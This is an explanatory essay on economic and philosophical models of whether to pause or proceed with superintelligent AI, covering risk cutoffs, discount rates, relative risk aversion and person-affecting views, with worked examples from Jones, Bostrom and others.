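# How discounting, risk aversion and concern for living people change the choice between pausing and proceeding with AI

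## What a pause decision weighs

A pause on artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate delay in building or deploying more capable systems, of any length up to a permanent halt. Most people who call for one fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than humans, could escape human control and kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue for a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. Others think an indefinite moratorium would be right even if the chance of extinction were only one in ten. Opponents of a pause would rather proceed, meaning build and deploy without deliberate delay, because they expect a successful launch to bring much faster economic growth and medicine that ends most disease and perhaps ageing.

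A few economists and philosophers have modeled this dispute formally. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines how much extinction risk faster growth is worth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) examines when launching would be best for people now alive. In such models, the answer can change from proceeding to pausing even if the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching advanced AI kills everyone, stays the same. Holding that probability at one value, here 20%, makes these changes easiest to see. Nobody has measured the probability, but 20% is among the risk levels Bostrom tabulates, which run from 1% to 99%.

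### Three options, each with its deaths

In economics, a social planner is a hypothetical decision-maker who picks the option with the highest total expected welfare. Here, the planner sets the AI launch date for the whole world. If the planner never launches, nobody dies of AI, but people go on dying of everything else, and the world stays exposed to wars, pandemics and risks from other technologies. If the planner launches now, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies at once and an 80% chance that death rates fall, by an amount that depends on what AI can do for medicine. If the planner launches later, ordinary deaths continue during the wait, but the probability of catastrophe may fall, provided that safety researchers use the time. If the probability stays at 20%, the pause only gives people some more years of ordinary life before the same gamble.

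Bostrom puts ordinary deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive (own calculation). Other counts are similar. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024), which uses United Nations data, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day, and *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025. A 20% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 1.64 billion lives, roughly as many as die in 26 years at the present rate (own calculation).

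That comparison is too crude to settle the choice. Ordinary deaths are mostly among the old, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children and prevent the births of everyone who might have come later. A successful launch wouldn't save all of the 62 million in its first year either, because new treatments take time to reach people. Counting deaths also leaves out how good the lives are. To choose between pausing and proceeding, the planner needs to compare whole futures on a single scale.

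### The risk cutoff

Let V(no AI) stand for the total expected welfare of a world that never launches, and V(AI succeeds) for the welfare of a world in which the launch goes well. Score the catastrophe at zero. With p for the catastrophe probability, launching now is worth

(1 − p) × V(AI succeeds) + p × 0

and it beats never launching when this sum is larger than V(no AI). Divide both sides by V(AI succeeds), rearrange, and the condition becomes

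p < 1 − V(no AI) / V(AI succeeds).

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which proceeding is still the better choice. Jones derives the cutoff in this form. Bostrom's simplest model has the same structure but uses expected years of life, weighted by quality, instead of welfare.

In the running case, the planner faces a 20% probability of catastrophe and should proceed only if a success is worth more than 1.25 times the status quo. If a success is worth 1.5 times the status quo, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, so the planner should proceed. If it is worth only 1.05 times the status quo, the cutoff falls to about 5% and the planner should not proceed.

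| Value of a success (never launching = 1) | Risk cutoff | Value of launching at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 0.84 | Do not proceed |
| 1.25 | 20% | 1.00 | Indifferent |
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.20 | Proceed |
| 3 | 67% | 2.40 | Proceed |

*Own calculations from the cutoff formula.*

Scoring death at zero is harmless in itself, because a utility scale has no natural zero point. Jones calls the choice "a free normalization". But the scoring leaves out bad launches that don't kill everyone. A future worse than death would need a negative score, which would lower the cutoff, while a disaster with many survivors would need a positive score, which would raise it. Bostrom takes the possibility of survivors seriously because he doubts that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would necessarily kill every human.

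The formula only compares launching now with never launching, so pausing first can still be the best choice when the probability of catastrophe is below the cutoff. Suppose again that a success is worth 1.5, and that a hypothetical pause would halve the catastrophe probability from 20% to 10%, while deaths and lost time during the wait would reduce the value at stake by 3%. Never launching is worth 1, launching now is worth 1.2, and pausing and then launching is worth 0.97 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.31 (own calculation). Pausing is therefore the best of the three options, even though 20% is well under the 33% cutoff.

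All disputes about the benefits of AI are disputes about the two V's. Their ratio depends on how much richer people would become, how much longer they would live, and how the planner adds up welfare across years, lucky and unlucky outcomes, and people.

### Time, risk and who counts

Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. It is easily confused with other reasons for discounting. People may be richer in thirty years, so that an extra pound does less for them, or they may not be alive to enjoy it. Someone with no pure time preference could still discount the future for both reasons.

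HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British government's guidance on comparing costs and benefits over time, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5% a year, made up of three parts. Pure time preference accounts for 0.5%, and an allowance for unpredictable disruptions such as natural disasters accounts for 1%. The remaining 2% is a wealth effect, which follows from the Treasury's assumption that consumption per person will grow by 2% a year. For effects on health and life, the Treasury drops the wealth effect and uses 1.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. The Treasury writes ρ for the whole 1.5%, so its ρ is broader than the one defined above. A benefit thirty years away keeps 36% of its weight at the standard rate and 64% at the health rate. With pure time preference alone, it would keep 86% (own calculation).

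Keeping these components separate also prevents double counting. Bostrom models the chance of dying directly and therefore keeps it out of ρ. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) observe that the 1% allowance within the Treasury's 1.5% rate mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of obsolescence in unspecified amounts. A model of AI that included a 20% catastrophe probability and a death rate, and also used the Treasury's 1.5%, would count some of the same dangers twice.

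Relative risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast extra income, or extra life, loses value as a person has more of it. Suppose someone who spends $40,000 a year can toss a coin that permanently doubles their spending on heads and permanently cuts it on tails. The largest cut they would risk depends on γ. In a standard utility function in economics, which Jones also uses, spending c is worth c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ is 1. A person with γ = 0, who values every dollar equally, would risk a fall to zero. With γ = 1 they would risk a fall to $20,000, with γ = 2 a fall to about $26,700, and with γ = 3 a fall to about $30,200 (own calculation).

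The bad outcome in the gamble on AI is death, so the planner needs to know how much better it is to be alive than dead, which the risk-aversion parameter γ alone doesn't determine. Jones therefore adds a constant to the utility function, chosen so that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

The decision also depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. On this view, extinction is terrible because some eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the generations who would never be born add nothing to the loss.

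On an impersonal view, good lives count equally whether or not the people who would live them already exist. The loss from extinction then also includes all the good lives that would have followed, possibly over a very long future.

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and discounts welfare at later dates. Their cutoffs could therefore differ even if they agreed about AI.

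### Facts and values

Some inputs to these models, such as the catastrophe probability, death rates with and without AI, and the rate of safety progress, r, are questions of fact, even if nobody can yet answer them. r is the yearly proportional fall in the catastrophe probability while launch is delayed, so at an r of 10%, a probability of 20% falls to 18% after a year. Other inputs, including ρ, γ and the choice of who counts, are values. Two people could agree on every probability and death rate and still disagree about launching, without either being wrong about the facts.

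Some of the factual inputs are more reliable than others. Statisticians can calculate death rates from recorded deaths, but they have no past superintelligence launches from which to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Jones describes the yearly extinction risks in his first model, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up".

Jones and Bostrom both simplify mortality to a constant hazard, a fixed yearly probability of dying, written m0 for the world without advanced AI and m1 for the world after a successful launch. Jones sets m0 at 1%. Bostrom sets it at 2.5%, which reproduces an average remaining life of 40 years. The actual death rate is lower than either, at 0.76%, because the world's population is fairly young and most people's risk of dying lies decades ahead. Bostrom's rate fits the average remaining life, but it makes a short pause look more harmful than it is, because it implies some 200 million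 deaths in the first year when the real figure is about 62 million (own calculation).

The values are partly empirical, because modellers infer ρ and γ from behaviour. Bostrom takes his γ for years of life from health economics studies that estimate how people value longer and shorter lives. Jones's factor of six comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. He starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years to live, which works out to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of about $40,000.

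Pure time preference is harder to determine this way. Freeman and Groom report that some conceptions of welfare require it to be zero while others allow a positive number, and that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce. Based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, they advise keeping it at 0.5%. They check the risk-free part of the overall discount rate against yields on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other countries' guidelines. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, told the same review that the right number is zero, because anything higher favours present generations over future ones, which is hard to justify morally. Bond yields cannot settle that moral objection. The philosopher Hilary Greaves's survey of the discounting debate over climate change covers both the link to observed interest rates and the ethical arguments for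 and against a positive rate.

The Treasury has so far partly accommodated both camps. For projects that run beyond 50 years, it asks analysts to repeat the calculation without pure time preference and report the difference. Freeman and Groom would drop this second calculation and have analysts show the undiscounted benefits over time, so that fairness between generations can be discussed separately. They also think no standard discount rate suits projects so large that they might change the economy's growth rate, which presumably include launching superintelligence. For such projects, they ask for an explicit analysis of welfare.

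Behaviour is still some evidence about values. If a planner's γ implied that people should turn down gambles they accept every day, that would be a reason to doubt that γ. But those gambles involve people's own money and small risks to themselves, such as taking a slightly more dangerous job for slightly higher pay. Using such choices to evaluate a one-in-five chance of death for everyone at once is a large extrapolation, and whether to make it is partly a value judgement.

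## Growth economists: how much extinction risk is prosperity worth?

Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, makes that extrapolation in *The AI Dilemma*, which he circulated in November 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. The paper contains two models. In the first, the planner decides how long to run a productive but dangerous AI. In the second, the planner takes or refuses a single gamble, as in the running case.

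### How long to let AI run

Suppose that advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year while it runs, compared with the 2% annual growth in US living standards over the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance that AI kills everyone. The planner chooses in advance how many years, T, to run it. For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, so either everyone dies at the start or consumption jumps to the higher level and stays there.

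Write g for the growth rate and δ for the yearly extinction risk. Consumption rises from c0 to c = c0 × e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT), so expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c0 × e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c. One more year of AI costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It also brings growth worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain, that is, when δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule

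v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the average American, it is Jones's factor of six. Population size and the discount rate multiply the cost and the gain equally, so they cancel out. How much the planner cares about the future therefore makes no difference in this model.

With growth (g) of 10% and a yearly extinction risk (δ) of 1%, g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v(c), is only six years of consumption today, so the planner switches AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, so v(c) rises. The planner switches AI off when v(c) reaches 10.

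How long v(c) takes to reach 10 depends on γ. Today's consumption is set at 1. With γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only when log c is 4 and consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over those years is 33%. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. The planner then stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

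At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches AI on, even with γ = 1. Jones thinks that both 1% and 2% are well within the range of reasonable uncertainty, yet the planner with γ = 1 runs AI for forty years at 1% and not at all at 2%. Whether the planner starts doesn't depend on γ, because Jones fits every version of the utility function to the same factor of six. In every version, the highest yearly risk at which the planner starts is 10%/6, or about 1.7% (own calculation).

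At γ = 1, the best length of time to run AI is long partly because the model assumes that growth stops when AI does. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarises and extends the paper for non-economists, assumes 2% annual growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. With γ just above 1, these changes cut the best length of time from 37 years to 15.

### One launch, one risk

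In the second model, which yields the risk cutoff, launching AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and if people survive, growth is permanently faster. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. Without AI, the mortality hazard is 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones sets pure time preference minus the birth rate at 1%, and adding the mortality hazard gives an effective discount rate of 2%.

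When γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows. A permanent stream of 7, discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350, which is the upper limit on what higher consumption can achieve. Actual utility falls short of 7 by 1/c each year, so the discounted total of these shortfalls must be subtracted from 350. The shortfall is 1 in the first year and shrinks as consumption grows. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With AI, consumption grows at 10% a year and the total is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

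Jones's utility function is bounded, meaning that utility has a ceiling, whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum annual utility that any income could provide. Ordinary growth will close much of the remaining gap without AI, and AI can only close it sooner. Even a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, only raises welfare from 325 to 350 and the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk to 7.1%.

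| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

*Risk cutoffs from Jones.*

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on γ above 1. His distaste is understandable, but disliking the conclusion is little evidence about how fast extra income loses value.

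Houlden reports an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that new products change what money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago probably had a worse life than someone with unlimited wealth today, because they couldn't buy modern medicine or electronics. If AI produces such inventions, it raises the ceiling as well as moving people towards it. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, AI would have to raise the ceiling from 7 to about 8.3 to raise the cutoff to 20% (own calculation, assuming the increase comes at launch and benefits everyone equally). Nobody knows how to measure such an increase, but less than a fifth doesn't seem outlandish for a technology that could multiply consumption many times over.

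### Lives against lives

Jones then supposes that successful AI also halves the mortality rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

Longer lives have this effect because the gain is measured in years of life, as is the loss from extinction. Extra income adds less and less utility as people get richer, whereas an extra year of life is worth as much as any other year. In Jones's model a person may die of cancer or of AI, and only the total chance of dying matters. Jones presented the work in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, an online lecture series at Princeton, which summarised the change in its notes as a trade of "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

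The size of the jump follows from the effective discount rate. Halving mortality lowers that rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. Even if people had no use for more income, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25% (1 − 1.5/2) in exchange for longer lives. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 both lie just above 25%.

With γ close to 1 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 35%, so a planner facing a 20% probability of catastrophe should proceed. With γ = 2, the cutoff falls to 4.9%, so the planner should not proceed. If mortality also halves, the cutoff rises to 29% and the planner should again proceed. A smaller drop in mortality, from 1% to about 0.69%, would raise the cutoff to 20% at γ = 2 (own calculation).

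Some of this gain comes from having more people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner counts everyone alive at each date. He addresses this with an example in which the same number of people are born every year and all have the same fixed lifespan. If the planner does not discount, doubling that lifespan still justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%. But doubling it also doubles the number of people alive at any one time.

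### Estimates of γ for consumption

If AI only makes people richer, the choice depends heavily on where γ lies between 1 and 2. With 10% growth and unchanged mortality, Jones's cutoff equals 20% when γ is about 1.19 (own calculation). In the running case, the planner should proceed only if γ is below this value. Published estimates of γ fall on both sides of it.

One method is to ask people how happy they are and measure how quickly the effect of income fades as income rises. *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six surveys that together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined value of 1.26. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* (Groom and Maddison, 2019) used evidence from income taxes, consumption over time, consumer demand and insurance. Its central estimate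 is 1.5, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, the value then used in official British guidance. The Treasury's current wealth effect still implies a value of 1, since it equals the assumed growth rate.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate people's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift spending between years. They found that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others. After correcting for it, they put mean risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists tend to assume higher values in their models than researchers estimate, which is a reason for caution about Jones's choices of 2 and 3.

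| γ | Source | Risk cutoff | Verdict at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elminejad and colleagues, economics | 36% | Proceed |
| 1.26 | Layard and colleagues | 17% | Do not proceed |
| 1.5 | Groom and Maddison | 10% | Do not proceed |
| 2 to 7 | Elminejad and colleagues, finance | 4.9% to 0.3% | Do not proceed |

*Own calculations from Jones's formula, with 10% growth and unchanged mortality.*

These studies do not all measure the same thing. Someone may dislike gambling with their income and still be willing to save for a richer old age. In Jones's utility function, a single number, γ, governs both attitudes, as well as how much more a dollar does for a poor person than for a rich one. Havranek reviewed the evidence on how readily people shift consumption over time and concluded that most of it is inconsistent with an elasticity above 0.8. In a function like Jones's, γ is the inverse of that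 elasticity, so it would be at least 1.25. But his later review with Elminejad and Irsova, which covers risk aversion, gives a mean of 1 for economics.

Whether the AI gamble is worth taking depends on how quickly extra income loses value compared with being alive, and the happiness surveys arguably come closest to measuring that. Hammitt (2026), writing about policy analysis, warns that every method of estimating how the value of extra income changes with income rests on strong assumptions. No one has surveyed people at 55 times today's average consumption, so the ceiling on utility is extrapolated from the much narrower range of incomes that people have now. On balance, the estimates count against taking a 20% risk for income alone, but a γ of 1, which would reverse that conclusion, is still a defensible reading of the evidence.

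### Why another growth model gives far lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question with γ between 0.7 and 2 and growth under AI between 5% and 40% a year. In their model, AI does not lower mortality. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, their cutoff is 45% at γ = 1, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. (Their text misprints 0.28% as 0.0028%.) They consider a γ above 1 realistic and conclude that the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero.

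Growiec and Prettner's cutoff at γ = 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's, although they assume faster growth. The main reason is that they value life far more highly relative to death. Jones fits his utility function to what people pay for safety, whereas Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at subsistence, the minimum needed to stay alive. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model (own calculation). No one behaves as if a year of life were worth anywhere near 47,000 years of consumption. Their smallest cutoffs therefore deserve little weight, but in both models the cutoff falls steeply once γ passes 1.

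Growiec and Prettner point out that economists estimate γ from how individuals spread their spending over time, and that the same number may not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They call the subject "uncharted territory".

### Whose γ, and whose income

Both models assume that everyone has the same γ, but the people who decide may have a different one. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and who may feel that their competitors leave them no alternative. Jones raised a similar concern in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an interview for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. If the entrepreneurs who design AI tolerate more risk than the average person, he said, they may take gambles that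 the average person would refuse. On Jones's numbers, a founder with γ = 1 would launch AI at a 20% risk of extinction, while a public with γ = 1.5 would want the risk below about 10%.

The risk people will accept depends on their income as well as their temperament. Extra money is worth more to the poor, so Jones expects poorer people and poorer countries to accept larger gambles. With γ = 2, 10% growth and unchanged mortality, the cutoff is 2.4% for someone who consumes $80,000 a year, twice the American average. It rises to 10% at $20,000 and 21% at $10,000, which is just enough to accept the running case (own calculations). The last figure is shaky because at that income the formula values a year of life at less than a year's consumption, which Jones doubts can be right. Still, the direction is clear, and a planner who relies on American data will be more cautious than much of the world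 would be.

That argument only works if the poor share in the growth. Critics of the paper have called it naive to assume that AI would benefit everyone equally, and Jones does give everyone the same 10%. If most of the extra income went to the rich, who value it least, the poor would bear the same risk of death for little in return. The cutoff for the whole world would then be lower than Jones's.

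### Made-up risks and missing births

The results of Jones's first model vary greatly with its made-up yearly risks. The second model avoids this problem because its result is a cutoff, which anyone can compare with their own estimate of the danger. The cutoff still depends on the assumed benefits, but more on some than on others. At γ = 2, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption only moves the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%, and halving the value of a year of life from six to three only moves it to 8.7% (own calculation). Halving mortality raises it about sixfold, but Jones offers no forecast for that assumption, only the argument that an AI able to speed growth so much would surely also improve medicine.

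Some critics argue that, with so many coefficients unknown or a matter of opinion, the mathematics adds nothing to the simple point that people who don't care much about enormous wealth won't risk much to get it. Jones partly agrees, telling SIEPR that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive. But the models also produce results that few people would have guessed. In them, boundless wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, and a planner who accepts only a 4.9% risk for 10% growth would accept 29% if AI also halved mortality.

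Another criticism is that Jones lets AI change death rates but not birth rates. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post that drew no comments, replaces the two with a single rate of population growth. If AI delivers a singularity and also raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff rises from 30% to 52%. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so a planner who expected a fast-growing population would accept almost certain extinction. harsimony worries that a society that used such a rule repeatedly would ensure its own ruin.

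To prevent this, harsimony makes extra people count for less as the population grows. One version gives a cutoff of 36%, but that figure depends on an unfortunate choice of scale. It sets today's population to 1 and values population by its logarithm, so today's population starts with a value of zero, the same as extinction. A more cautious version uses the actual population and gives a cutoff of 8%. Under that version the planner should refuse the 20% gamble, while under the other three the planner should accept it.

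Neither of Jones's models allows the danger to fall with time or effort. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk, and says that his calculations apply once it can fall no further. A follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), lets spending lower a one-time extinction risk that starts between 0 and 2%. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of the spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income, even with no weight on future generations. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money could do little to reduce it.

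## The argument from people alive today

In Jones's second model, halving mortality raised the cutoff far more than any amount of money did. Bostrom bases his whole case on longer lives. He counts only people alive now, and income matters in his models only as part of their quality of life.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette, which almost no prize could justify playing because anyone who declines stays alive. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people alive today will die even without superintelligence. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that everyone will die if anyone builds it, he says that this will happen within a few decades anyway.

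He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation itself is much riskier, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. A sensible patient would ask how large each risk is, how long they would live after surgery and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

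Bostrom puts the average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now therefore raises expected remaining life if

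(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any catastrophe probability p below 97%. In the running case, launching gives an expected 1,120 years and never launching gives 40. If ageing turned out to be untreatable and success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%. The running case would still pass, with 48 expected years against 40. A better quality of life after the launch would raise both cutoffs.

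The argument doesn't depend on optimism about AI. Someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 90% would still expect to live another 140 years if AI were launched, more than three times their current remaining life expectancy. It also requires no unusual moral premises, only that living people have an interest in staying alive. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative because a superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents, infections and suicide.

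Bostrom claims less for the argument than many of his critics suppose. In reply to comments on the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share in a decision. He left the impersonal analysis for later and warns that it "might never get done". He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

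The heart patient has months to live, while the average person has decades. For someone with decades left, 1,400 years of life is still worth a large risk, but that person also has time to wait for a better surgeon.

### How long to wait

To work out how long to wait, Bostrom assumes that the probability of catastrophe falls at a steady rate r before launch, while people die at a rate m0 of 2.5% a year. If the launch goes well, the death rate drops to m1, about 0.07% a year, so anyone still alive then can expect to live about 1,400 more years (1/m1).

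Suppose the risk now stands at p and the planner considers waiting one more year. During that year the risk falls by about r × p, which adds r × p/m1 years to expected life. People also live through the year itself, which is worth 1. On the other side, each person has a chance m0 of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − p)/m1 years that the launch would have given them on average. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

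r × p/m1 + 1 > m0 × (1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying through by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The planner should wait to launch until the catastrophe probability falls to the threshold on the right-hand side, or launch at once if the probability is already lower.

In the running case, suppose the risk falls by 10% a year. The formula uses a continuous rate, so r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. At a risk of 20%, waiting another year adds about 30.5 years of expected life and takes away 28 (own calculation). After about eight months, the risk reaches 18.6% and the gain from waiting no longer exceeds the loss, so the planner launches.

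Waiting those eight months adds less than one year to an expectation of 1,120 years. Waiting five years would lower the expectation by about 26 years, or 2%, compared with launching at once (own calculations). The expectation changes so little around the best launch date that small changes in the assumptions can move that date by years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Threshold for launch | Wait, starting from 20% |
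|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months |

*Waits from Bostrom; thresholds are own calculations from his formula.*

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting adds almost no safety while people keep dying, so the planner may as well launch now. If it falls by 90% a year, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it within 16 months. The longest wait in the running case is about 3.3 years, which occurs when the risk falls by roughly 25% a year (own calculation). With no progress, the threshold is 97%, the same as in the choice between launching now and never launching.

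Waits of several decades appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years. Bostrom's table shows 14.3, apparently a misprint. At a 99% risk that never falls, the planner should never launch.

Some readers find the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Raising it would hardly change the timing, because even an unlimited lifespan would raise the threshold only to 19.2% and cut the wait to about five months. But if success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 6.4% and the planner would wait almost 11 years (own calculations). The case for launching within months therefore depends on AI defeating ageing, though launching eventually could be justified without it.

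### The death rate at launch

The eight-month answer also depends on the assumed constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which is about three times the actual rate. This error affects the timing rule, because comparing launching now with launching a little later depends on people's chance of dying in that interval. It doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, because that calculation uses only the average remaining lifespan of 40 years.

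Replacing the 2.5% death rate with the world's actual rate of 0.76% lowers the initial threshold from 18.6% to 6.1%. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, a risk that began at 20% and fell by 10% a year would take about 11 years to reach the threshold (own calculations).

The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Suppose it starts at 0.76% and grows by about 3.7% a year, the steady rate at which remaining life averages 40 years. The planner then launches after a little over eight years, when the death rate has reached about 1% and the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 8.3%. That raises expected remaining life to about 1,200 years, 80 more than launching at once (own calculations). The steady rise is a simplification, and a proper answer would use death rates for each age and country. But the planner would very likely still wait years rather than months, because the eight-month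 figure is right only if the death rate at launch is about 2.5%.

The correction matters less when safety progress is fast. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the correction lengthens the wait from 2.6 years to 4.1. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the wait grows from 1.3 years to 1.8. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the planner still launches at once (own calculations).

Death rates could also change for other reasons. Bostrom thinks a sudden change around the time superintelligence becomes possible would more likely be a rise than a fall, since weaker AI might help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war, while new medicines would still have to pass clinical trials. A higher death rate would favour an earlier launch.

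A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would instead favour waiting longer. He imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then harm them no more than a ten-year delay would today, and most could expect to live to see the launch. In the undiscounted formula, if m0 fell to m1, the threshold would be zero and the planner would wait for as long as the risk kept falling.

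Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it would change the answer considerably. The complaint is fair, because in his main tables he models safety progress in detail but implicitly assumes there is no chance of an independent cure for ageing.

### Who gains from speed

An average death rate hides large conflicts of interest. Someone so old or ill that they have a 10% chance of dying this year has a personal threshold of 48%, so they should want an immediate launch in the running case. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that success would bring, so at first she loses almost nothing by waiting. If her yearly risk of dying stayed flat until she was 30 and then doubled every eight years, she would want to wait about 24 years, until the risk of catastrophe had fallen to 1.6% (own calculations). Unlike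 surgery, which can be scheduled separately for each patient, a superintelligence launch would affect both people at once.

Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and expects that, other things equal, the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable will want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. People with bad lives lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds, and people with little time left cannot wait for better odds. People's concern for each other may reduce the conflict without resolving it. A grandmother may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandson may want a faster launch for her sake, and Bostrom thinks these two effects roughly cancel.

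He then adds a moral argument for speed. On a prioritarian view, a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. A prioritarian would rather give an extra hundred dollars to a poor person than to a rich one, even if both would get the same use out of it. Since the worse off tend to gain from an early launch, giving them extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

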